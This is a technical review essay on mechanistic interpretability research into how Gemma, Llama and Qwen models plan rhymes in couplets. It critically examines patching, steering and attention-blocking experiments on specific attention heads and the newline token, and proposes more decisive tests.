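Patching individual heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma-3-27B at the newline had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how much they attend from the newline to the rhyme word and patched the highest-ranked ones together. Three heads attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word: L30H4 (weight about 0.99), L28H14 (0.97) and L28H15 (0.95). L30H5 and L28H29 complete the top five.

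Replacing the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Replacing all five raised the corrupt rhyme rate to 46 per cent, nearly three quarters of the 63 per cent produced by replacing the whole residual stream.

A jump like this can occur even if every head contributes equally. Suppose the original rhyme starts with a logit advantage of 18 over the new one, and replacing each head reduces it by 4. If the model can choose only between these two rhymes, the results are:

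| Heads replaced | Logit advantage of the original rhyme | Lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 14 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 5 | −2 | 88% |

The first head in this example has as much effect as the fifth, but counting rhymes doesn't show it, while measuring the logit difference would have. The null result for single heads is therefore weak evidence that no single head matters.

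The result also doesn't show that all five heads are necessary. Because the researchers added heads in order of attention weight, the last two might have a large effect as a pair while the first three contribute little. Testing all 31 non-empty subsets of the five heads would settle this.

Ma and Rui then used path patching to isolate the route from the rhyme word through these heads:

1. Run the original prompt with the residual stream at the rhyme word replaced by the one from the other prompt, and store each head's output at the newline.
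2. Run the original prompt again, unchanged except for the stored outputs of the chosen heads.

Path patching the same five heads gave a corrupt rhyme rate of 57 per cent, or 90 per cent of the rate for the whole stream. Path patching is normally the stricter test, but it adds little here because the two prompts differ only in the rhyme word. If the first step replaces that word's stream at every layer, the heads should produce the same outputs as in an ordinary run on the other prompt, and the difference between 46 and 57 per cent may be mostly sampling variation. With only five pairs of prompts, the interval for the recovered share is wide enough to extend beyond 100 per cent.

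The controls are more convincing. Random sets of heads gave a rate of zero at every size, as did a "comma control" set, presumably heads chosen for their attention to the comma. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline also gave zero, with an upper bound of 4 per cent. The MLPs couldn't have moved the rhyme from another position, but they could have transformed it into a form that later heads can use. The result suggests that the heads' outputs are enough to carry the rhyme.

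Patching more than five heads made path patching less effective. The rate was between 44 and 57 per cent for five to nine heads, 47 per cent for ten and 32 per cent for 15. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as evidence of a sparse mechanism. That peak may be chance, because they compared the set sizes on the same few prompts, but the fall to 32 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the added heads may make the new rhyme less likely. If so, other components must offset them, because replacing everything at the newline raises the rate to 63 per cent.

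These heads fit the simple case of copying. L30H4 attends almost entirely to the rhyme word, so changing the rhyme must mainly change what the head copies. The head probably wouldn't count as a routing head under Jacopin's narrower definition, which requires a change in attention. Path patching restricts only the first half of the route, because any later head can read the rhyme once it is at the newline.

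### Two heads that bring the rhyme to the second line

Maar and colleagues studied the second half of the route, after steering 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words and wrote 85 first lines for each group to compute the steering vectors. To steer from rhyme $C_1$ to rhyme $C_2$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, they added

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{x}^{\,C_2}_{\ell,i} - \bar{x}^{\,C_1}_{\ell,i}\right)$$

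to the residual stream, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the lines for that rhyme. They added it at a single token and a single layer, then let the model write the second line.

Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, although less well in the two that were weakest at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, and its result shows that Gemma3 27B is not the only open model with a route through the newline. Size alone can't explain which models have the route, since Gemma2 9B has it and Gemma3 12B does not.

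Jacopin objects that a fixed multiplier of 1.5 makes models hard to compare, because the vectors' lengths ranged from 4.0 in a Llama model to 116.1 in a Gemma model. This concern is fair, but the vectors come from each model's own activations, which also differ in size. The objection matters less for the result at the newline, because patching requires no multiplier and gives the same result for Gemma-3-27B.

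Maar and colleagues looked for heads that carry a planned rhyme in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and found points in the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next-word prediction. One example begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring". The model favours "every trick" without steering, but "sun and rain" when steered towards words that rhyme with "rain".

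At "enduring", the choice is between "sun" and "every". The logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" is −2.60 without steering and 5.48 with it. The researchers then removed the steering and replaced the outputs of only two heads, L30H3 and L31H15, with their outputs from the steered run. The difference became 4.61. The two heads therefore recovered

$$\frac{4.61-(-2.60)}{5.48-(-2.60)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

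of the steering effect. The researchers did this for four couplets.

| First line ends in | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "pain" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "wing" | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "height" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the last couplet, patching recovered two thirds of the effect, but the model's original continuation remained more likely. Four hand-picked couplets are a small sample, and the researchers report no comparison with other pairs of heads. Still, patching two heads recovered most of the effect in every case, which would be surprising if many heads contributed equally.

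Throughout the second line, both heads attend almost only to the rhyme word and the newline. However, they affect the prediction significantly only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. Since their attention hardly changes, something later in the model must determine when the rhyme affects the prediction.

The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 probably do this, since replacing their outputs with those from the steered run recovered almost the whole steering effect. They also have to do more than pass the rhyme on, because "sun" doesn't rhyme with "rain". To favour "sun", the model has to find a phrase that fits both the required sound and the meaning of the line so far.

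L30H3 and L31H15 don't seem to carry plans in general. When Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of questions, for example from "an eye" towards "a heart", these two heads contributed little. Head L39H13 seemed particularly important, and the final MLPs again had a large effect on the prediction.

### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents some property of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Storing the rhyme at the newline is forward planning, and favouring "sun" because "rain" can follow is backward planning. These criteria are less demanding than those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which requires a single representation to pass two tests.

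To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues hid the first line of a couplet, removed the last word of the second line, and had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model produces a word that rhymes with "brick" more often for this line than for lines written for other rhymes, the line's wording must have been leading towards that rhyme.

All 23 models scored above chance. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to their original one, so steering changed the words leading up to the final word as well as the final word itself.

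This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning for couplets in Qwen3. But their main test kept steering the model while it completed the lines, which may have hidden any help from the wording. When they also had the model complete the lines without steering, it produced the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time after the steered wording and nearly 100 per cent of the time after the original wording. This is some evidence that the wording mattered, but Hanna and Ameisen had selected original lines that rhymed, which inflates the higher figure.

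A model can also pass the test by Maar and colleagues with very little planning. The test removes only the last word, so a model that retrieves the rhyme three words before the end and writes "sun and" will score well. The researchers separately measured how early in the line steering changes the text, but an early change may not help the rhyme. The two studies are compatible if most models prepare the last few words of a line and few prepare the whole line.

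### Does normal generation use the newline?

Patching the newline shows that later positions can read a rhyme from it, but not that they do so in a normal run, where the rhyme word holds the same information. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the representation might influence the output only when an experimenter inserts it.

The researchers' own data give one reason to doubt that the second line depends mainly on late heads that read the rhyme word. When they patched the rhyme word after layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B and left the newline intact, the effect on the rhyme dropped sharply. If the second line relied mainly on those heads, it should have followed the replacement. The model must have been using information that had already left the rhyme word, and the newline is the only other position where patching changed the rhyme. The argument isn't conclusive, because heads in lower layers of the second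 line could also have read the original word before the patch.

Maar and colleagues tested normal use more directly by blocking attention in Gemma3 27B. They compared four conditions:

- no blocking
- no attention to the rhyme word
- no attention to the newline
- no attention to either

Blocking both positions badly hurt the model's ability to rhyme. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, though its wording led to the rhyme most often when neither was blocked. (The block on the rhyme word presumably applied only to the second line, since the newline couldn't otherwise have obtained the rhyme.)

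So the model can rhyme without attending to the newline. But blocking that attention can understate how much the model normally uses the newline. If a head divides its attention between the newline and another position that carries the rhyme, blocking the newline moves that attention to the other position, and the head copies the same rhyme as before.

In Ma and Rui's experiment, most lines followed the patched newline even though the original rhyme word was still visible. Together with the small loss from blocking, this makes it likely that Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the newline, though not exclusively. A better test would remove only the rhyme from the newline, by averaging over many rhymes, and hold the later heads' attention fixed. Any loss would then measure how much the newline's content contributes when the heads read from their usual positions.

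Gemma2 9B also appears to store the rhyme at the newline after the first line without any intervention. Maar and colleagues found a feature in layer 20 that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also systematically active on that newline, but not on the newline after the second line, where the model has no rhyme left to plan. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't respond to steering at the newline, has a similar feature that showed no such activity there.

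### A choice of word or a required sound

Many models don't need to store a rhyme in advance, because they can fetch it from the rhyme word at any time. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found a clear case of this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word, such as "clean" or "track", and patched each head by replacing its output with its output for the other word. One head, L12H13, accounted for 0.48 of the normalised logit difference between the two answers. The next highest component reached 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

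At the last token of the prompt, L12H13 attends to the given word and writes in the direction of tokens that sound like it. For "clean", these include a Hindi token pronounced "een". Two heads in layer 14 have almost the same attention pattern. When the researchers removed all three heads, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token and began to spell its answers in pieces. When they left any one of the three in place, the model behaved normally.

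These heads retrieve a constraint only when the model needs it. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to do something similar when writing couplets, though researchers haven't yet identified the heads responsible. Patching the rhyme word would change the ending even if that word only supplied a sound to match.

Gemma-3-27B stores rhyme information at the newline before writing the second line, but this information may be only a constraint, not a choice of word. The first line already requires a rhyme with "fright", and the model could copy that requirement to the newline without having chosen "night", "light" or any other word. Ma and Rui counted any line with the new rhyme as a success, so their experiments can't distinguish a stored rhyme requirement from a chosen word.

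Maar and colleagues came closer by comparing prompts that share a rhyme but lead to different words. They collected first lines that led the model to end the couplet with "night" at least 80 per cent of the time, and others that did the same for "light". They found only a handful of each. They used these lines to compute a steering vector for the newline and tested it on "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which allows either ending.

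Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Both effects were weaker than those of steering towards a different rhyme. The newline therefore seems to carry mainly the required sound in Gemma2 9B, and perhaps also some preference for a particular word in Gemma3 27B. Even that apparent preference may reflect the couplet's topic, because first lines that strongly suggest "night" are likely to be about darkness. The vector could carry this topic before the model has selected a word. Comparing first lines that share a topic but lead to different rhyming words would separate these possibilities.

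## Attention shifts after a planned rhyme is changed

Jacopin changed the rhyme information in two small models and then looked for heads whose attention changed in response, whereas patching replaces a chosen head's output and tests whether the rhyme changes. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention of head L21H5 changed most, and Jacopin concludes that this head carries the planned rhyme to the output. But Jacopin didn't remove or patch L21H5, and the head acts at too early a layer to have carried the new rhyme in this experiment.

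### What Jacopin means by prolepsis

"Prolepsis", from the Greek for "a taking beforehand", is Jacopin's term for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, certain attention heads carry that answer to the output, and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. Jacopin reports the pattern in both rhyming and factual recall.

The second version of the paper, from July 2026, narrows the claims about rhyme. The first version presented the experiment as a replication of the planning site in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newline between two lines. But in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt, and later experiments found that it has no effect at the newline. The second version also drops an exploratory analysis that had read feature activations from the wrong place in the model, though none of the interventions relied on that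 analysis.

### Adding a new rhyme at each token

Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when the prompt was a single line, but it rhymed 78 per cent of the time after a rhyming couplet. Jacopin's prompts therefore contain a couplet, a third line with a new ending and the start of a fourth line. One of them ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", which calls for a word such as "out". The experiment has four steps:

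1. Suppress the transcoder features for the natural rhyme group, such as "-out".
2. At one token, add a feature for a word from another group, such as "around".
3. Measure the probability that the next word is "around".
4. Repeat with the feature added at each of the other tokens.

The probability of "around" stayed near $5\times10^{-8}$ at every token except the last, where it rose to 0.457. The effect was far weaker for most other words in all three transcoders.

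| Model and transcoder | Injections | Strongest at the last token | Reached a probability of 0.1 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 426,000 features | 136 | 70% | 9 | $7.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Gemma, 2.5 million features | 264 | 62% | 16 | $8.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| Llama, 524,000 features | 47 | 85% | 4 | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ |

A model that doesn't plan rhymes could also produce the peak at the last token. Jacopin chose the features by comparing the direction each one writes with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and kept the features whose directions were closest to an English word's vector. Both models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. Adding the "around" feature at the last token therefore raises the logit of "around" directly.

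In the strongest injection with the larger Gemma transcoder, the feature for "black" gave "black" a probability of 0.522. This feature is in layer 25, the last layer, so no attention layer comes after it, and adding it at an earlier token can't affect the next word. The "around" feature writes only in layers 22 to 25, so its effect could travel from an earlier token only through heads in the last three layers.

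The direct effect may also explain why so few injections succeeded. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, all nine injections that reached 0.1 came from rhyme groups whose features closely match particular words.

The experiment measures the probability of the next token. But *Examples*, part of the documentation for candle-mi, the software Jacopin wrote for these experiments, describes the peak as a decision made several tokens before the rhyming word.

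### A head that attends less to the rhyme word

To find out how the decision reaches the output, Jacopin measured how much each of Gemma's 208 heads attends from the last token to the token where the features change. Jacopin calls a head a routing head if this attention changes significantly. Three heads ranked highest with the smaller transcoder.

| Head | Attention before | Attention after | Change |
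|---|---|---|---|
| L21H5 | 0.316 | 0.270 | −0.046 |
| L20H6 | 0.107 | 0.134 | +0.027 |
| L17H4 | 0.493 | 0.508 | +0.014 |

Jacopin interprets the changes as a handover in which L21H5 withdraws from the old rhyme and L20H6 picks up the new one. With the larger transcoder and "can" in place of "around", L21H5's attention again changed the most, but it fell only from 0.316 to 0.307. Each result comes from a single prompt, and the identical starting values suggest that both used the same one.

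Part of this interpretation can't be right, because all three heads compute their attention before layer 22, where the "around" feature first writes. They therefore can't respond to "around" or copy it. They can still respond to the suppression of the "-out" features, one of which writes from layer 16 onwards. In the run with the larger transcoder, the "can" feature writes only after the last attention layer, so no head could respond to it.

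The choice of suppressed features also limits which heads the experiment can find. With the smaller transcoder, the earliest suppressed feature was in layer 16, and the ten heads that changed most were in layers 17 to 24. With the larger transcoder, the earliest suppressed feature was in layer 20, and the top ten heads were in layers 21 to 25.

When Jacopin added "around" without suppressing "-out", L21H5 changed by −0.0035, about 13 times less than with suppression. The total change across all heads fell from 0.191 to 0.017. A simpler explanation than Jacopin's, which is that suppression clears a channel that the new feature then fills, is that suppression causes almost all of the attention change. With the paper's settings, adding "around" alone shouldn't change any head in layer 21, and Jacopin doesn't explain the 0.0035 change. A run with suppression alone would measure its effect directly,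 but Jacopin doesn't report one.

### Which token the experiment changed

In the settings for the attention measurement, the changed token is at position 23. Counting from a start marker at position 0, this is "about", the rhyme word that ends the third line. The newline after it is at position 25, and the last token, a space, is at position 31. Candle-mi also uses "about" as the default site in a related experiment.

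So this measures how much the last token attends to a rhyme word whose content the experimenter has changed. But when Jacopin tried adding "around" at each token, adding it at that word had no visible effect on the prediction. If both experiments used the same prompt, as their settings suggest, the attention changed in a run where the new rhyme didn't reach the output.

In the run where "around" became likely, the feature was at the last token, where the model also predicts the next word. The feature can affect that prediction through the residual stream and the MLPs at the same position, so no attention head has to carry it to another position.

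Jacopin later repeated the attention measurement with the features changed at the last token. L21H5's attention rose by 0.023, but this isn't comparable to the earlier fall of 0.046. The code measures attention from the last token to the changed token, which are the same token here, so the 0.023 is a rise in the last token's attention to itself.

### L21H5 still needs a causal test

Jacopin's paper reports no ablation or patching of any individual head. Candle-mi can block attention edges, but its documented example uses a different task, completing "The capital of France is". Blocking attention from the last token to the first in a middle layer raises the probability of "Paris" in Gemma from 3.9 to 6.7 per cent.

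The change in L21H5's attention doesn't show that the output changed as a result. The head might write nothing that distinguishes one rhyme from another, or other heads might compensate when its attention falls.

The measurement can also miss most of a head's effect. Suppose L21H5 copies the old rhyme from "about" with a strength of 4. A fall in attention from 0.316 to 0.270 lowers the head's contribution from 1.26 to 1.08. Erasing the rhyme from "about" while attention stays at 0.316 lowers the contribution from 1.26 to 0. This larger effect wouldn't count under Jacopin's definition because attention doesn't change.

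A better experiment would change the rhyme word, restore L21H5's original output at the last token, and measure how much of the original rhyme's logit returns. Restoring only the head's attention weights would show how much of that recovery depends on which positions it attends to. If restoring L21H5 alone had no effect, groups of heads would still be worth testing, since *Where's the Plan?* found an effect in a larger Gemma model only when several heads were patched together.

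### Different heads in Llama

No single head in Llama 3.2 1B stands out across prompts. For each of five prompts, the table lists the head whose attention changed most and the earliest layer in which the experiment changed a feature.

| Natural rhyme and added word | Earliest changed layer | Head that changed most | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-at", "that" | 14 | L15H28 | +0.023 |
| "-ee", "that" | 9 | L15H8 | −0.004 |
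| "-ore", "that" | 1 | L6H12 | +0.025 |
| "-oo", "that" | 11 | L14H22 | −0.051 |
| "-at", "for" | 1 | L9H13 | +0.023 |

Jacopin suggests that Llama rhymes unreliably because it spreads the information over too many heads. The evidence is that Llama's total change in attention was larger than Gemma's, even though no single head dominated. But that total sums over all heads, and Llama has 512 heads to Gemma's 208.

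Five heads were among the ten that changed most for at least two prompts. All five are in layers 5 to 11, and Jacopin treats them as Llama's recurring planning heads. Four of them recur only in the two prompts where the earliest changed layer is 1. The same feature, which represents the word "for", is suppressed in one of these prompts and added in the other, so these four heads may respond to "for" and have no particular role in planning.

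### The comparison with factual recall

Jacopin then looked for the same pattern in how Llama recalls facts, using 89 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. In each pair, Jacopin replaced the residual stream at a token of the subject with the stream from the other prompt, four layers at a time. Replacing layers 0 to 3 changed 22.5 per cent of predictions, and replacing layers 8 to 11 changed 17.6 per cent. Replacing layers 12 to 15 changed none of 596 predictions. Averaged over all layers, replacing the stream at a subject token changed 15.2 per cent of predictions, compared with 3.4 per cent for other words in the prompt.

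The head whose attention changed most often was L15H8, in the last layer. It usually attended less to the subject after the replacement. None of the five recurring planning heads was among the ten leading heads for factual recall, and Jacopin concludes that the two tasks share a pattern but use different heads.

That lack of overlap is weak evidence, because five heads chosen at random from 512 would miss a given set of ten about 91 per cent of the time. L15H8 also changed most for the "-ee" rhyme, but Jacopin discounts this because it didn't recur for other rhymes.

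The difference in depth is hard to interpret too. Jacopin reports that planning heads are in the middle layers and factual heads in the late ones. But in the rhyme experiments, heads in the middle layers could respond only if the changed features came before them. The prompt with changes from layer 14 onwards could affect only heads in layer 15, and all ten of its leading heads were there. (The paper nevertheless lists L11H0 as a recurring head for that prompt, which contradicts this.)

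### Why steering works in other studies

Before suppressing one rhyme group and adding another, Jacopin tried six other ways to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Some added transcoder features without suppressing the old rhyme, while others steered with average differences between rhymes or replaced the whole residual stream at one token. None made the target word the model's top prediction. Steering with differences did work on facts, where adding the difference between France and Germany gave "Berlin" a probability of 39.3 per cent. Jacopin infers that the model stores facts, but not planned rhymes, as directions in the residual stream.

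This seems to contradict *What’s the plan?*, which changed rhymes in many models with simple steering. But the experiments differ in three ways:

- **Position.** Jacopin intervened near the end of an unfinished line, while the other study steered at the first line's rhyme word or the newline.
- **Metric.** Jacopin checked the next token, while the other study let the model write a whole line.
- **Target.** Jacopin required one particular word, while the other study accepted any word with the new rhyme.

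A steering vector that encodes only "rhyme with 'rain'" could pass the second kind of test and fail the first. Jacopin also judged the later method more leniently than the first six, since it only had to raise the target word's probability. Replacing the residual stream clearly affected the prediction, lowering the logit of the original top word by 9.72.

Jacopin attributes the six failures partly to the choice of metric and partly to a lack of suppression of the old rhyme. The second reason doesn't fit every method. Steering with the difference between two rhymes subtracts the old one as it adds the new one, and replacing the residual stream removes the old content entirely.

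Later experiments with candle-mi repeated the other study's method and scored the last word of the generated couplet. Steering then raised the rhyme score in Gemma 2 2B, where it had seemed to fail, most strongly at a multiplier of 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the score from 60 to 30 per cent. The Llama result may reflect disruption, since every couplet whose score changed went from a success to a failure. But the Gemma result is good evidence that the model's residual stream contains rhyme information that steering can influence.

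The null result at the newline conflicts less with other work, since *Where's the Plan?* found a clear effect there only in Gemma-3-27B.

### Whether later layers correct the answer

Jacopin tested which layers Gemma needs for rhyming by skipping groups of them while the model completed ten couplets.

| Layers skipped | Lines that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22 to 25 | 0 of 10 |
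| 24 and 25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin takes the third row as evidence that the model commits to its rhyme in layers 22 to 25. The fall from two rhymes to none could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about 47 per cent of the time if skipping the layers had no effect. The contrast between the last two rows is much stronger and suggests that layers 22 and 23 matter when layers 24 and 25 are skipped. But Jacopin didn't skip other groups of four layers for comparison, and L21H5 stayed in place throughout.

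The last row is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no later layer corrects an early decision. Rhyming became more common without layers 24 and 25, so in the normal run these layers often kept the model from rhyming. Something similar seems to happen in Llama, where rhyme words appear among the intermediate predictions in layers 11 to 14 and disappear by layer 15. Jacopin says that Llama searches for rhymes without committing to one. But if a rhyme counts as a commitment only when it survives the later layers, no result could show a later layer correcting a commitment.

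Jacopin also tried to override a rhyme directly. After suppressing "-out" and adding "around" at the last token, Jacopin added a feature for "back" at the same token in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The last column below is the logit of "around" minus the logit of "back", calculated from the two probabilities.

| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Logit lead of "around" |
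|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | $8.0\times10^{-10}$ | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | $9.8\times10^{-9}$ | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | 10.5 |

Jacopin calls the commitment irrevocable because "around" stayed far ahead. But the lead of "around" over "back" falls by about 2.4 with every step and shows no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued, "back" would overtake "around" at a strength of about 42. Equal strengths also don't guarantee equal effects on the logits, since the two features write different vectors.

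The experiment also added "around" in layers 22 to 25. The new rhyme was therefore still being added in each layer where "back" competed with it, so the later layers weren't free to correct anything. L21H5's attention couldn't respond to "back" at any strength, because "back" was added two layers later. Jacopin nonetheless counts the lack of response as further evidence of commitment.

Jacopin's claim that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12 doesn't follow from the factual experiment. Replacing the subject after that layer changes nothing, which shows that the model no longer needs that position, perhaps because heads at the last token have finished reading the subject. The experiment doesn't test whether a later layer could correct the answer at the last token.

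Jacopin acknowledges that a strong signal might persist for a more general reason. The residual stream keeps whatever later layers don't cancel, so an answer with a large lead would usually survive in any task, even without heads dedicated to maintaining it. Jacopin can't rule this out but thinks the use of different heads for rhymes and facts suggests dedicated mechanisms. But nobody has tested the effect of these heads on the answer.

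The general explanation fits the steady fall in the lead of "around" well, but it does not hold for every signal. In Jacopin's experiments with facts, later layers absorbed small steering vectors within one or two layers, and only vectors longer than about 1.2 times the difference between the two prompts' activations had a lasting effect. This suggests that later layers can cancel weak signals. One could test whether planned rhymes are special by adding an unrelated word to ordinary prose, matching its initial logit lead to that of a planned rhyme, and comparing how much of each lead remains at the output.
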